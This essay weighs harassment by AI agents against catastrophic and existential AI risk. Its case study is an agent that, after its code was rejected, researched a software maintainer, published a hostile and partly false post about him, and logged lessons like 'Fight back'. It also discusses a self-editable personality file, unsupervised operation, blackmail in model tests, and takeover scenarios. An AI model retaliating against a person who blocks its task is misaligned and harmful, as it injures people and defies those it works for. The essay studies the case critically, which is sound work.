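# Whether harm from automated harassment is comparable to the catastrophic risks of AI

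## The February 2026 incident and the question it raised

In February 2026 an AI agent published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used piece of free software, after he rejected the agent's code. People who work on AI safety mostly fear far larger events, and they disagree about whether this one should be discussed alongside them. Is the harm from automated harassment comparable to the catastrophic risks of AI, and if so, in what respect?

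An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and left to take actions, such as sending messages or publishing pages, over many steps. Automated harassment is abuse of a particular person that an AI system writes, targets or delivers, whether or not a human ordered it. A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills or ruins very many people, though laws and company policies set different thresholds. Existential risk is the narrower risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future. One hostile blog post does far less harm than either kind of event, but it drew attention because of how it seems to have come about.

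### From a closed proposal to a public attack

Shambaugh, an engineer in Denver, is a maintainer of matplotlib, the usual library for drawing graphs in the programming language Python. A maintainer decides which proposed changes an open-source project accepts. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of four posts under that title, that people download matplotlib about 130 million times a month and that coding tools had brought the project a surge of poor contributions. The maintainers responded by requiring new code to have a human in the loop who can show that they understand the change. A report by the radio station WTOP, *Are you ready for AI to defame you online* (2026), describes the rule as requiring humans to make the code, which is stricter than what Shambaugh wrote. Matplotlib's own developers use AI for some of their work.

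The proposal came from an account named MJ Rathbun on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. It answered an issue labeled "Good first issue", as the programmer Willison (2026) noted. The agent made a small change, replacing one function for stacking arrays of numbers with a faster equivalent in three places. MJ Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent's own log of the episode, reports that this cut the time from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, or 36%.

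Shambaugh closed the proposal because the issue was meant for human contributors. He had found the possible speed-up himself, and later explained that writing it up and timing it took longer than making the change would have. He did so to give a newcomer an easy first task. In further discussion, the maintainers decided that the gain was too fragile and too dependent on the particular machine to be worth having. The agent was therefore right that Shambaugh had rejected its proposal because it was an AI, but wrong to assume that the code would otherwise have been merged.

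The agent kept a detailed log of what it did next, including the commands it ran under the comment "Research the target". It pulled Shambaugh's profile and a list of his contributions, and found at least seven accepted performance improvements, one of them a 25% speed-up. It then published a post on its own website accusing him of hypocrisy, because his 25% speed-up had been accepted while its own 36% speed-up was rejected. It linked to the post in a comment on the closed proposal, but the link was wrong, so it deleted the comment and posted a corrected one. According to the log, all of this took two hours, starting from when the agent submitted its code.

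The post, *Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story*, ran to about 1,100 words. The agent wrote that its proposal had "threatened" Shambaugh, that he was insecure and guarding a "little fiefdom", and that the decision was prejudice. Shambaugh says the agent also searched the wider internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. The second post was the log, which ends with lessons for next time, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". Its next steps include watching whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down" and documenting future incidents to build a case for "AI contributor rights".

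The agent then apologized. Longterm Wiki's copy of *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026) opens with "I crossed a line". The agent called its response "personal and unfair", acknowledged that maintainers set limits for good reasons, and promised to keep its replies "focused on the work, not the people". All three posts are dated 11 February. The attack stayed online after the apology, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

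### OpenClaw and the personality file

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that turns a language model into an agent on the user's own machine. According to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a personal assistant for calendars, email and reminders. It was previously called WhatsApp Relay, Clawdbot and Moltbot, and its users favour crabs and lobsters because of these names. The agent shares its name with Mary Jane Rathbun, a zoologist who specialised in crustaceans. By mid-February 2026, less than three months after the first line of code, Willison counted 196,000 stars (bookmarks) for OpenClaw on GitHub.

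OpenClaw gives a model of the user's choice, commercial or open, access to tools and a set of plain text files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from a university research group, explains that each time the agent takes a turn, the software pastes those files into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before everything else. One of the files, SOUL.md, describes the agent's character, so the model receives that description every turn without the agent deciding to consult it. Periodic wake-up calls, known as heartbeats, let the agent act when nobody has written to it. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, also stresses that the software is designed to take the initiative on its user's behalf.

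The agent can also edit these files, including SOUL.md, which describes its character. The default version includes the sentence "This file is yours to evolve." In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a user describes opening the file and finding mostly default text, plus a short section of things the agent had learned. This is a mild case, but it shows that the file can change after its owner sets it up.

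The version that MJ Rathbun's operator later shared departs from the default in tone more than in structure. An operator is the person or organisation that sets up an agent, gives it instructions and can stop it. Where the default file has "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone", this one has "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" Further down come instructions to have strong opinions, to "call things out", to champion free speech, and this one:

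> Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you.

It comes under the heading "Don't stand down". A section called "The Only Real Rule" forbids being an "asshole" and leaking private material, and allows everything else as "fair game".

It is easy to see how a model playing this character would write an indignant essay after its code was refused. Shambaugh points to the lines on opinions, resourcefulness, calling things out and free speech. He also quotes a blogger, Theahura, who suspected the "god" and free speech lines but found the whole "a very tame configuration". Shambaugh agrees and finds the tameness remarkable, because getting a model to behave badly usually takes a jailbreak, a contrived prompt that defeats its safety training, and this file doesn't contain one. In *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, an interview with Weiss (2026) for an actuarial magazine,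 he went further and said that the agent was not that far outside its rails. On this view, a model predicts text that fits a role, and the internet has plenty of examples of proud, opinionated people lashing out.

We can only guess which line of the file, if any single one, caused the agent's behavior. Finding out would require running the same agent many times on the same model, with and without each line, and the operator says the agent switched between several models. The file may also have mattered less than people assume. The operator had told the agent to create a public website, blog often about its work, and handle replies by itself. Without a way to publish, a combative agent would have sent its combative message to its owner instead.

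### The operator's account

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduced in part, they described the project as "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute usefully to scientific software. They had set up the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts to protect their personal data. They rotated between models from different providers so that no one company could see everything the agent did. They told it to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them, submit the fixes and schedule its own reminders for nearly everything.

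After that, the operator says, they did very little beyond sending "five to ten word replies with min supervision". When the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". They deny ordering the attack and say they did not read the post before it went up. (The statement reads "I did tell it what to say", apparently a slip for "did not", since the sentence is part of a list of denials.) When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator replied only "you should act more professional".

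The agent then ran for six more days, and the operator did not explain why. Shambaugh guesses that they were too interested in the experiment's outcome to end it. He asked the operator to shut the agent down and GitHub to keep the account visible as a record, and the account became inactive. Earlier that month, Béchard (2026), in *OpenClaw*, had advised users to treat the software like a new hire, giving it minimal permissions and supervising it closely until they had reason to trust it. By the operator's own description, MJ Rathbun had neither minimal permissions nor close supervision.

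### Three explanations

Whether the attack was misalignment or misuse depends on who was behind it. Misalignment occurs when a system pursues ends, or uses means, that its developer and operator did not want, while misuse occurs when a person deliberately causes harm with an AI system. Shambaugh called the attack misaligned behaviour from the start, and compared it to tests at the AI company Anthropic in which models resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The term "misaligned" fits only if nobody told the agent to carry out the attack. In his fourth post, Shambaugh set out three possibilities and estimated the odds of each.

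Shambaugh puts the probability at 75% that the agent acted autonomously, writing and publishing the attack without the operator's instruction, review or approval. The main evidence is a record of its GitHub activity, which he compiled using a method from a reader, Robert Lehmann. It shows the account active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, with the attack published about eight hours in. The posts followed one another too fast for a person to have done the research and writing by hand, and they read like machine-written prose. The operator's statement, by contrast, is misspelt and rambling, and uses a different kind of apostrophe. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which a troll would have had little reason to arrange.

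Shambaugh sees a spectrum within that 75%. At one end, the operator wrote a belligerent SOUL.md and cared little about the consequences. The misspellings in the "God" and "1st ammendment" lines suggest that a human wrote them. At the other end, the file drifted as the agent rewrote it, partly influenced by its early time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Many of the lines read like a model's writing, and the operator claims not to know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added. Shambaugh thinks the truth is a mixture, in which the operator seeded a few lines, the agent made some of its own edits, and the operator monitored the result loosely.

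The second possibility, at 20%, is that the operator ordered the attack or watched it happen and approved. The operator is anonymous and waited nearly a week before offering what Shambaugh calls a half-hearted apology. They could have messaged the agent at any time during the 59 hours. They might have wanted attention or amusement. Money is another possible motive, because someone launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within an hour or two of the story spreading, though Shambaugh suspects this was the work of opportunists with no connection to the agent.

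Shambaugh assigned the last 5% to a human posing as an AI, either with no agent or by pasting text from a chat window. He didn't rule this out because, as far as he knew, no attack of the kind had happened before, and because an early study from Tsinghua University estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* raises the same doubt about Moltbook and calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged" agent.

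These odds are Shambaugh's own judgement, and he was the target. They seem reasonable, but the evidence excludes the third explanation much better than it separates the first two. The round-the-clock activity, the speed of the posts and the style of the prose all show that software did the writing, but not whether someone first told it to retaliate. Shambaugh conceded to Weiss that someone could have been steering it part of the time, though not all of it. The evidence against a secret order is the apology, the lack of further attacks, the lack of an obvious motive, and the operator's word. One reader of Shambaugh's fourth post, however, found the attack too different from the rest of the agent's blog and suspected that a person was role-playing through the agent.

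Outsiders can't verify much of this. Nobody has confirmed the operator's identity. The only activity logs are the public ones from GitHub, which would not include any private instructions. The operator may have altered or invented the SOUL.md. The agent published a matching copy, but that copy lacks the last several lines, and the operator could post to the same website. It is also unclear which model was running when the agent wrote the attack.

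The agent's own testimony does not help much. In a later comment it wrote that it had received guidance to stop arguing with maintainers only after the incident, but also that it had deployed itself. Its conduct after the story spread is weak evidence too because, as another reader pointed out, people had by then filled its pages with text designed to hijack language models or make them refuse. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6871* (2026) reasonably includes the word "Allegedly" in its title for the case.

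### What the attack did to Shambaugh

The attack disrupted Shambaugh's week. He spent hours that day drafting a reply, talked to several reporters, and called the period "extremely weird". Weiss writes that going public came at "tremendous cost to his privacy". But Shambaugh told Weiss that he was never fearful and that the post "didn't bother me personally". He was bothered that strangers might believe it, and by what the next such case might look like. He had called the post defamatory in February, but by the interview on 9 March he no longer thought it libelous, because the false parts did him no material damage and the damaging parts would be shameful only if he had turned away a person.

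He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. People who came to the story through his own account or the full GitHub discussion were much less likely to side with it. His count was informal and he was an interested party, but it suggests that the public reaction was mostly on his side and that the attack worked best on people who read nothing else. He wrote that his counter-story had worked "for now". None of the four posts reports a lost job or any other lasting damage, though he wondered what would happen when an employer's chatbot came across the agent's post while reviewing his application.

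Shambaugh was harmed a second time when the technology site Ars Technica covered the affair with quotations he had never written. He guessed that a reporter had asked a chatbot for quotes, and that the chatbot had made up plausible ones because his blog blocked it from reading the page. The site withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations, and its senior AI reporter apologised. Shambaugh saw this as an example of accountability working, because there was an institution to complain to and a person who took the blame, both of which were missing in the case of MJ Rathbun.

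He was also an unusually well-prepared target. He knew at once that he was probably dealing with an agent and not an obsessive stranger who might turn up at his door. He had already removed his details from data brokers and frozen his credit reports. In a discussion on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, he appears to have written that "Most other people would have had their lives devastated" and that copycats might still do the same to him. His claim about other people is a conjecture that this case cannot test. The known harm is a bad week, some lost privacy and a hostile page about him online.

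### Three senses of "comparable"

Shambaugh has argued that the exact degree of autonomy is interesting to safety researchers but makes no difference to everyone else, because either way personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace. That may be right for the people attacked. Whether the degree of autonomy matters when comparing harassment with catastrophe depends on what "comparable" means, and people who argue about this case often use the word differently.

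One meaning of "comparable" is equal in severity, which is how bad a single event is, counted in deaths, injuries, money or lasting damage to lives. The MJ Rathbun case is nowhere near a catastrophe on that measure, and Shambaugh himself called it a "baby" case. Total harm is still open to argument, since many small harms might add up to a large one, and so is expected harm, which is an event's severity multiplied by its probability. None of these measures depends much on who gave the order.

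Which explanation is correct matters a great deal if "comparable" means alike in cause. If the first is correct, an agent with a harmless task attacked a person who was in its way, without instructions to do so, and some researchers fear the same failure mode in far more powerful systems. If the operator ordered the attack, it was misuse, and the resemblance mostly disappears. Even under the first explanation, the resemblance is partial. Safety researchers use "loss of control" to mean that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them, but MJ Rathbun's operator could have switched it off on any of those six days.

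The remaining sense concerns evidence. An event can be trivial in itself and still change a reasonable person's estimate of something worse. Shambaugh had this in mind when he told Weiss that the case should be a "warning shot", meaning an incident small enough to survive that shows a larger danger clearly enough to change what people do. Little is known about the case, which limits what it can show. It makes it likely that an agent with an ordinary configuration can harass someone in this way, but it provides almost no evidence of how often agents will. Matias (2026), who expects both deliberate and unintended harassment by agents to become more common, was still asking on social media in November whether anyone was collecting examples. Estimating a rate would require such a collection, the number of agents running, and some idea of how many attacks go unreported.

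## The view that the harm is minor beside a catastrophe

If "comparable" means equal in severity, the two harms are far from comparable. MJ Rathbun's post caused one man a bad week and some loss of privacy, while the events that AI safety researchers worry about would kill dozens of people, or thousands, or everyone. Some people conclude that the two don't belong in the same discussion, even if they share causes, because listing them together gives a false idea of their size. Two camps that otherwise agree on little hold this view.

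Some people who fear that AI could cause extinction don't want the public to confuse that risk with online rudeness. People who first meet the phrase "AI safety" in a story about an insulting blog post may reasonably assume it is about manners, and a company could then seem to have dealt with it by making its models polite. The remedies also hardly overlap. Tighter permissions, a named operator and a quick way to take pages down would probably have been enough to deal with MJ Rathbun, but they would do little against a system that can outwit the people who built it.

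The other camp thinks the attention to this case shows how little evidence of danger the AI safety field has. People have long written angry posts about open-source maintainers, and if a person had written this one, few people outside matplotlib would have heard of it. One sceptic in an online discussion of the case called AI safety a marketing exercise that makes an ordinary program look powerful, and asked to see a successful demonstration of danger.

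That challenge was fairer in February than it is now, because an unreleased OpenAI model has since broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had not been monitoring the model because it underestimated what the model could do. The breach weakens the sceptics' argument, but it is also a better example of a serious incident than the blog post, which gives people who fear extinction another reason to leave the blog post out.

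### What counts as a catastrophe

Lawmakers and companies have had to define catastrophe in order to regulate it, and the February incident falls far short of each definition.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which most people call SB 53, became law in September 2025. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model did at least one of the following:

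- gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acted without meaningful human supervision in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, in a human, to murder, assault, extortion or theft
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Shambaugh's case fails nearly every part of this test. It caused no deaths or injuries and no known loss of property. The list of conduct doesn't include defamation or harassment. Extortion is the closest item on it, but the agent published its attack instead of threatening to. The agent hadn't evaded control, since its operator could have shut it down at any time. Outsiders don't know whether the model behind it was large enough to count. The case seems to meet only one element, the lack of meaningful supervision.

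The legal definition requires the harm to come from a "single incident". An agent that harassed thousands of people separately, and drove more than 50 of them to serious injury, might never meet the definition, because a court could treat each case as its own incident. Since the definition leaves out small harms from the start, it can't settle whether they add up to something large.

New York's law is nearly identical. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to change it. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 and they take effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* has the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion as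 California's law, and the same list of conduct. It adds that a fall in the value of shares is not property damage. An agent whose smears cut a company's stock market value by $1 billion would therefore not have caused a catastrophe under New York's law.

The threshold of 50 is arbitrary. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version of SB 53 that set it at 100. But even if the threshold were a single death, the February incident would not meet it.

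OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for handling its models' most dangerous abilities, sets a much higher bar. It counts a harm as "severe" only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI explains that it also works on lesser harms, and that it set the bar high so that the worst risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". This policy is roughly what the extinction camp wants.

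Before it tracks a kind of risk closely, OpenAI also requires the harm to be plausible, measurable, beyond what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Automated harassment largely meets these criteria, but it is not severe enough to be on the list. It is plainly plausible, and researchers could probably measure it. A troll in 2021 could have written the same post about Shambaugh, but not thousands of researched posts about thousands of people at little cost. Victims feel the harm at once.

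OpenAI also has a second, lower threshold for catastrophe. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with laws such as California's, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It acknowledges that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophe differently. An accident that killed 500 people would meet this threshold but not the Preparedness Framework's. The higher threshold may also change. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer fit the systems the company was building. OpenAI was still applying it on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* announced that a model had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

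### How likely the worst is

This view needs some idea of how likely the catastrophe is, as well as how large it would be, because a catastrophe that will never happen shouldn't outrank a harassing blog post that was actually published.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He spoke after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, presents the estimate as what could happen without proper safeguards. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, omits that condition, which makes the claim considerably stronger.

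Hubinger also thinks the risk from current models is low. TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, a Chinese news brief, reports that he is mainly worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, which might arise once AI systems can improve themselves. His 10% estimate is therefore about superintelligence rather than agents like MJ Rathbun.

In public lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Christiano co-invented the standard method of training models on human feedback, founded the Alignment Research Center and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. He reportedly puts the risk at about 10% for the coming year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) and near 50% over three years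 if the AI companies fail to take proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*).

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, summarising his interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), says Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. This estimate covers only what such a system could do, which is presumably why it is higher than his 10% estimate for a takeover.

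Hubinger's and Christiano's numbers are estimates for different events. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with goals of their own are in charge, and that a person trying to stop them would be as helpless as a person trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, which is a weaker claim than extinction. However, in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, Gibbs (2026) quotes him telling his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them.

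All of these numbers are judgements, because there is no record of past takeovers from which to calculate a rate. The views of two worried experts may also not represent the field. They know the systems well, but people who think a danger is large are more likely to spend their careers on it.

Franzen, a technology journalist, thinks fears of an AI catastrophe are overblown. He argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, and that people would have other powerful AI systems on their side. The first argument is weak, because a system can understand what people value without valuing it too. The second is better, but it holds only if people can control the systems defending them. Franzen worries more about humans who use AI to hurt each other.

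### A worked example

Expected harm combines the severity of an event with its probability. Suppose one incident of harassment does as much harm as 0.01 of a death, and a given catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening. Both numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and nobody has measured either. The number of incidents that would match the catastrophe's expected harm is its death toll multiplied by its probability, then divided by 0.01.

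| Catastrophe | Deaths | Expected deaths at 1% | Equivalent incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disaster at the threshold in California and New York | 50 | 0.5 | 50 |
| "Severe harm" at OpenAI, taken here as 5,000 deaths | 5,000 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Extinction | 8 billion | 80 million | 8 billion |

(The last column matches the number of deaths only because the two stipulated figures, each one in a hundred, cancel out.)

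Someone who accepts these numbers and uses "catastrophe" in the legal sense would have to treat fifty incidents of harassment as equally bad in expectation. For extinction, the equivalent is eight billion incidents, or about one for every person alive. The view that harassment is minor is therefore much stronger when the comparison is with extinction than when it is with a disaster that barely meets the legal definition. Such a disaster is much closer in size to the blog post than to extinction, because fifty deaths is 5,000 times the stipulated harm of one incident, while extinction is 160 million times fifty deaths.

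The figure of 0.01 is probably too high for Shambaugh. If a typical death takes away 40 years of life, 0.01 of a death is about five months, and he had a bad week. Even if that whole week counts as lost, his case comes to about 0.0005 of a death, and it would take around 1,000 like it to match a 1% chance of 50 deaths. Other victims of automated abuse suffer much more, so it would take fewer cases like theirs. These adjustments make little difference to the comparison with extinction. Even at 0.01 of a death per incident, the probability of extinction would have to fall to about one in 16 billion before 50 incidents matched it.

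Some philosophers would reject the exchange rate. In *What We Owe to Each Other*, T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped in a television station who is suffering painful electric shocks and can't be freed without interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks we should free him however many people are watching, because no viewer stands to lose anything comparable. By similar reasoning, no number of bad weeks would outweigh a death, so mild harassment would rank below even the smallest catastrophe in the table, at least if the deaths were certain. It is less clear how Scanlon's reasoning applies to only a 1% chance of those deaths.

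Where the next hour of work should go depends on how much that hour would reduce each harm, not on which expected harm is larger. It is much easier to see how to help the target of a hostile post than how to make extinction less likely.

### Bostrom on existential risk

Counting 8 billion deaths may still understate the difference. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that extinction differs in kind from other harms because it also removes everyone who would have lived later. He sorts harms by how many people they affect and how badly. One of his examples of a harm that a single person can endure is a stolen car, and the harm to Shambaugh belongs somewhere near it. Existential risks are at the other extreme because they affect all future generations and allow no recovery.

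Bostrom draws on a thought experiment by Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to think the larger difference was between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was far larger, because the surviving 1% could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time.

Bostrom calculates that there is room for 10^16 future lives if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save a hundred million lives in expectation. He concludes that anyone acting for humanity as a whole should, as a rule of thumb, put avoiding existential catastrophe first. Harassment is tiny on this scale, and so is a disaster that kills 50 people. The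 takeover Christiano describes could count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, provided it was permanent and ruined humanity's prospects.

The argument depends on the premise that it is a loss when people who might have lived are never born. Many philosophers deny that this is a loss, or at least that it is comparable to a death. Without that premise, only the 8 billion people alive today would count, but their deaths would still be enough to make the harm from harassment minor by comparison.

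### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Reasoning like this can justify almost anything if nothing limits it. Bostrom's short 2009 dialogue, *Pascal's Mugging*, shows how. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him a fantastic reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can keep raising the reward until even a minute chance that he is honest makes handing over the wallet the better bet. In the same way, anyone who can describe a big enough disaster could demand that we drop every smaller problem, including a stranger's ruined reputation.

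The usual reply is that the researchers' probabilities are not tiny. Homeowners insure against fires that are much less likely than one in ten. We could refuse Pascal's mugger by ignoring every probability below, say, one in a million, and we would still count Hubinger's 10% and a sceptic's 1% in full.

This seems right, but it won't persuade someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a billion. On the stipulated numbers, that person's expected loss is eight deaths, equivalent to 800 incidents of harassment, which makes the comparison close. The reply also concerns the chance of the disaster, not how much any one person or policy changes that chance. The change can be tiny even when the risk is large, and Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point is a change of this kind.

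Ignoring small probabilities creates problems too. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas prove that any theory for ranking gambles must accept at least one of three unwelcome results. It may recommend giving up a sure thing, however good, for a minuscule chance of something vastly better. It may allow us to pass up an enormous gain to avoid a minuscule extra risk. Or it may rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. Everyone therefore faces this problem, not only people who fear AI. People who fear AI can mostly avoid it by basing their case on probabilities of a few percent and on people who are already alive.

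### A certain harm against a guess

It can seem callous to weigh the attack on Shambaugh against the 10% estimate and conclude that the attack matters less. The attack happened to a particular man, while the estimate is someone's opinion about the future.

The calculation already allows for some of this. It counts the harassment in full, because the harassment certainly happened, and counts extinction at only 1% of its size. Discounting extinction again for uncertainty would count the same doubt twice. The people who might die are also real, even if nobody can say which of them a given precaution would save. Governments are right to pay for flood barriers and vaccines, even though nobody can say whom those will save either.

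Still, engineers design flood barriers using records of past floods, and we have no such records for estimating the risk of extinction. When estimates are this uncertain, it is reasonable to give some extra weight to a harm that we can observe and know how to fix. It is hard to say how much. Closing a gap of 8 billion to one would take an enormous amount of extra weight, but a modest amount could reverse the comparison with a 1% chance of 50 deaths.

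The objection is most persuasive when it concerns what people owe each other. MJ Rathbun's operator should have stopped the agent whatever the odds of extinction, and a greater danger did not excuse six days of inaction. Switching off the machine would have taken nothing away from research on superintelligence. The relative size of the two harms matters to a foundation, legislature or newspaper that has to divide limited money and time between them.

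## The view that the same failure will do more harm in more capable systems

Many people who took the attack on Shambaugh seriously were thinking about later agents. They accept that the agent, MJ Rathbun, did little damage, but they think this was because it was weak, and that a stronger agent that behaved the same way could do much worse.

Shambaugh wrote in his first post that watching young AI agents get angry was "funny, almost endearing", but that the right response was terror. He imagined the same kind of research aimed at someone with a secret. Many people reuse usernames across open social media accounts without realizing that an AI could link them. Someone who received a text message full of intimate details might pay $10,000 in bitcoin to keep an affair quiet, and some people would pay to stop a false accusation. In his second post, Shambaugh predicted that new versions of these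 agents would get much better at accomplishing their goals within a year. He thought they threatened hiring, journalism, law and public debate, all of which assume that a reputation is hard to destroy and that someone can be held accountable for destroying it.

The blogger Theahura, who admits to being "a bit of an AI doomer", argues in *Tech Things* (2026) that an agent can cause harm without intending to. Theahura gives the example of a language model that reads the phrase "enter the nuclear codes:". The most likely next words are the codes, whether or not the model intends to start a war. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who founded a nonprofit opposed to the race to build superintelligence, goes further in *Rogue AI is already here* (2026), treating the attack as one of several signs that an AI takeover is getting closer.

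### The argument in steps

Put together, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The agent met an obstacle to its task.
2. It treated a person as the obstacle.
3. It tried to coerce that person, and nobody had asked it to.
4. Nobody was watching it.
5. No central party could shut it down.
6. Each of these can also be true of a stronger system with more access.

Therefore a stronger system could coerce people in the same way and do far more harm.

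The first two premises are well supported. Matplotlib had closed the agent's proposal, and the agent blamed Shambaugh by name. The agent wrote "Judge the code, not the coder" in the comment linking to its post, which Willison quotes.

The third is less certain, partly because the operator may have ordered the attack, though Shambaugh thinks that unlikely. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but also that an owner could easily prompt one to do it.

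"Coerce" may also be the wrong word. A blackmailer makes a threat and holds the damage back until the victim decides. MJ Rathbun published everything at once and kept nothing to bargain with, which looks more like revenge. Shambaugh described it both ways to Weiss, calling the case "retaliatory" but also saying that the AI had "decided to go through a human to get to its goal". The agent was probably applying some pressure, since it posted its link on the closed proposal, where the maintainers could still have changed their minds. The difference matters here because an agent that coerces people when coercion gets results will tend to do so more as it gets better at it, while an agent that lashes out as part of playing a touchy character needn't do so more as it becomes more capable.

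The fourth premise is true by the operator's account. Shambaugh notes that people like OpenClaw because they can start an agent and come back in a week to see what it has done. Theahura compares this to a driver letting go of the steering wheel. The premise will probably hold for stronger agents too, because owners have even less reason to check on an agent that rarely makes mistakes.

The fifth is half true. Shambaugh notes that OpenClaw is free software on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, and that it can run on models no company controls. Theahura likewise concludes that nobody can call Google and report the user. But the operator could have stopped MJ Rathbun at any time, and GitHub, which hosted both its account and its website, could have taken down the attack, though nobody had the job of noticing it. That was still the case in September, when *AI agents could break the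 open web* (Jung, Avin and Strait, 2026) called for new online infrastructure to track agents' actions and govern what they are allowed to do.

The argument depends mostly on the sixth premise, which is only that these things *can* be true of a stronger system. That is enough to show that a much worse version of the February attack is possible, but not that one is likely.

### More attacks and worse attacks

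People who say the harm will "scale" may mean that there will be more attacks like this one, or that a single attack will do more damage.

Suppose that one agent in every 10,000 attacks somebody in a given month. This figure is invented, since nobody has measured the real one. At that rate, 100,000 agents would produce 10 attacks a month and 10 million agents would produce 1,000, even if the agents became no more capable. If better training cut the rate to one in a million, 10 million agents would produce 10 attacks a month.

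Shambaugh wrote that one person with a hundred agents could affect thousands of people. At the hypothetical rate, a hundred agents acting on their own would attack someone about once every eight years. Harm on the scale he describes would therefore require a person to order the attacks, which would make it misuse rather than a failure of the agents.

A thousand attacks a month would be a serious problem, but each would give one person a bad week. Losses from extortion would also add up slowly. If every victim paid the $10,000 that Shambaugh imagines, it would take 100,000 victims to reach the $1 billion in California's definition of a catastrophe. At 1,000 victims a month, that would take more than eight years, and a court would still have to treat the whole campaign as one incident for it to meet the definition.

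Automated harassment on a large scale could perhaps do more harm than the sum of the individual cases. Shambaugh told Weiss that the systems for dealing with libel and extortion were built for offenders with "a single-digit number of targets", and that taking a couple of years to get somebody into a courtroom is too slow for what is coming. If complaints arrive faster than courts can hear them, even people with a good case lose their protection. That would be a real loss to society, though a much smaller one than the deaths of thousands of people.

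A catastrophe requires a single incident to do vastly more harm, and a steady rate of misbehavior is far from enough to show that this will happen. A stronger model must still tend to act against people unasked. It must also have access to something that many lives or livelihoods depend on, such as a hospital network or a bank's payment system, and enough skill to exploit it. Finally, people must either fail to notice in time or be unable to stop it. Quick detection and intervention matter little when the harm is small. MJ Rathbun ran for six days after its attack and did little further harm, but an agent with access to a hospital's computers could do serious harm in that time.

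These four conditions (the tendency, the access, the failure to notice and the failure to stop it) aren't independent. A system that is good at breaking into computers can get access that nobody gave it, hide what it is doing, and copy itself to machines its operator can't reach, so a single ability could supply three of the four. The chance of all four could therefore be higher than the 6% or so that comes from giving each an even chance and treating them as independent. This overlap is the best reason to think that harm per incident could rise steeply with ability, and it has more to do with hacking than with harassment.

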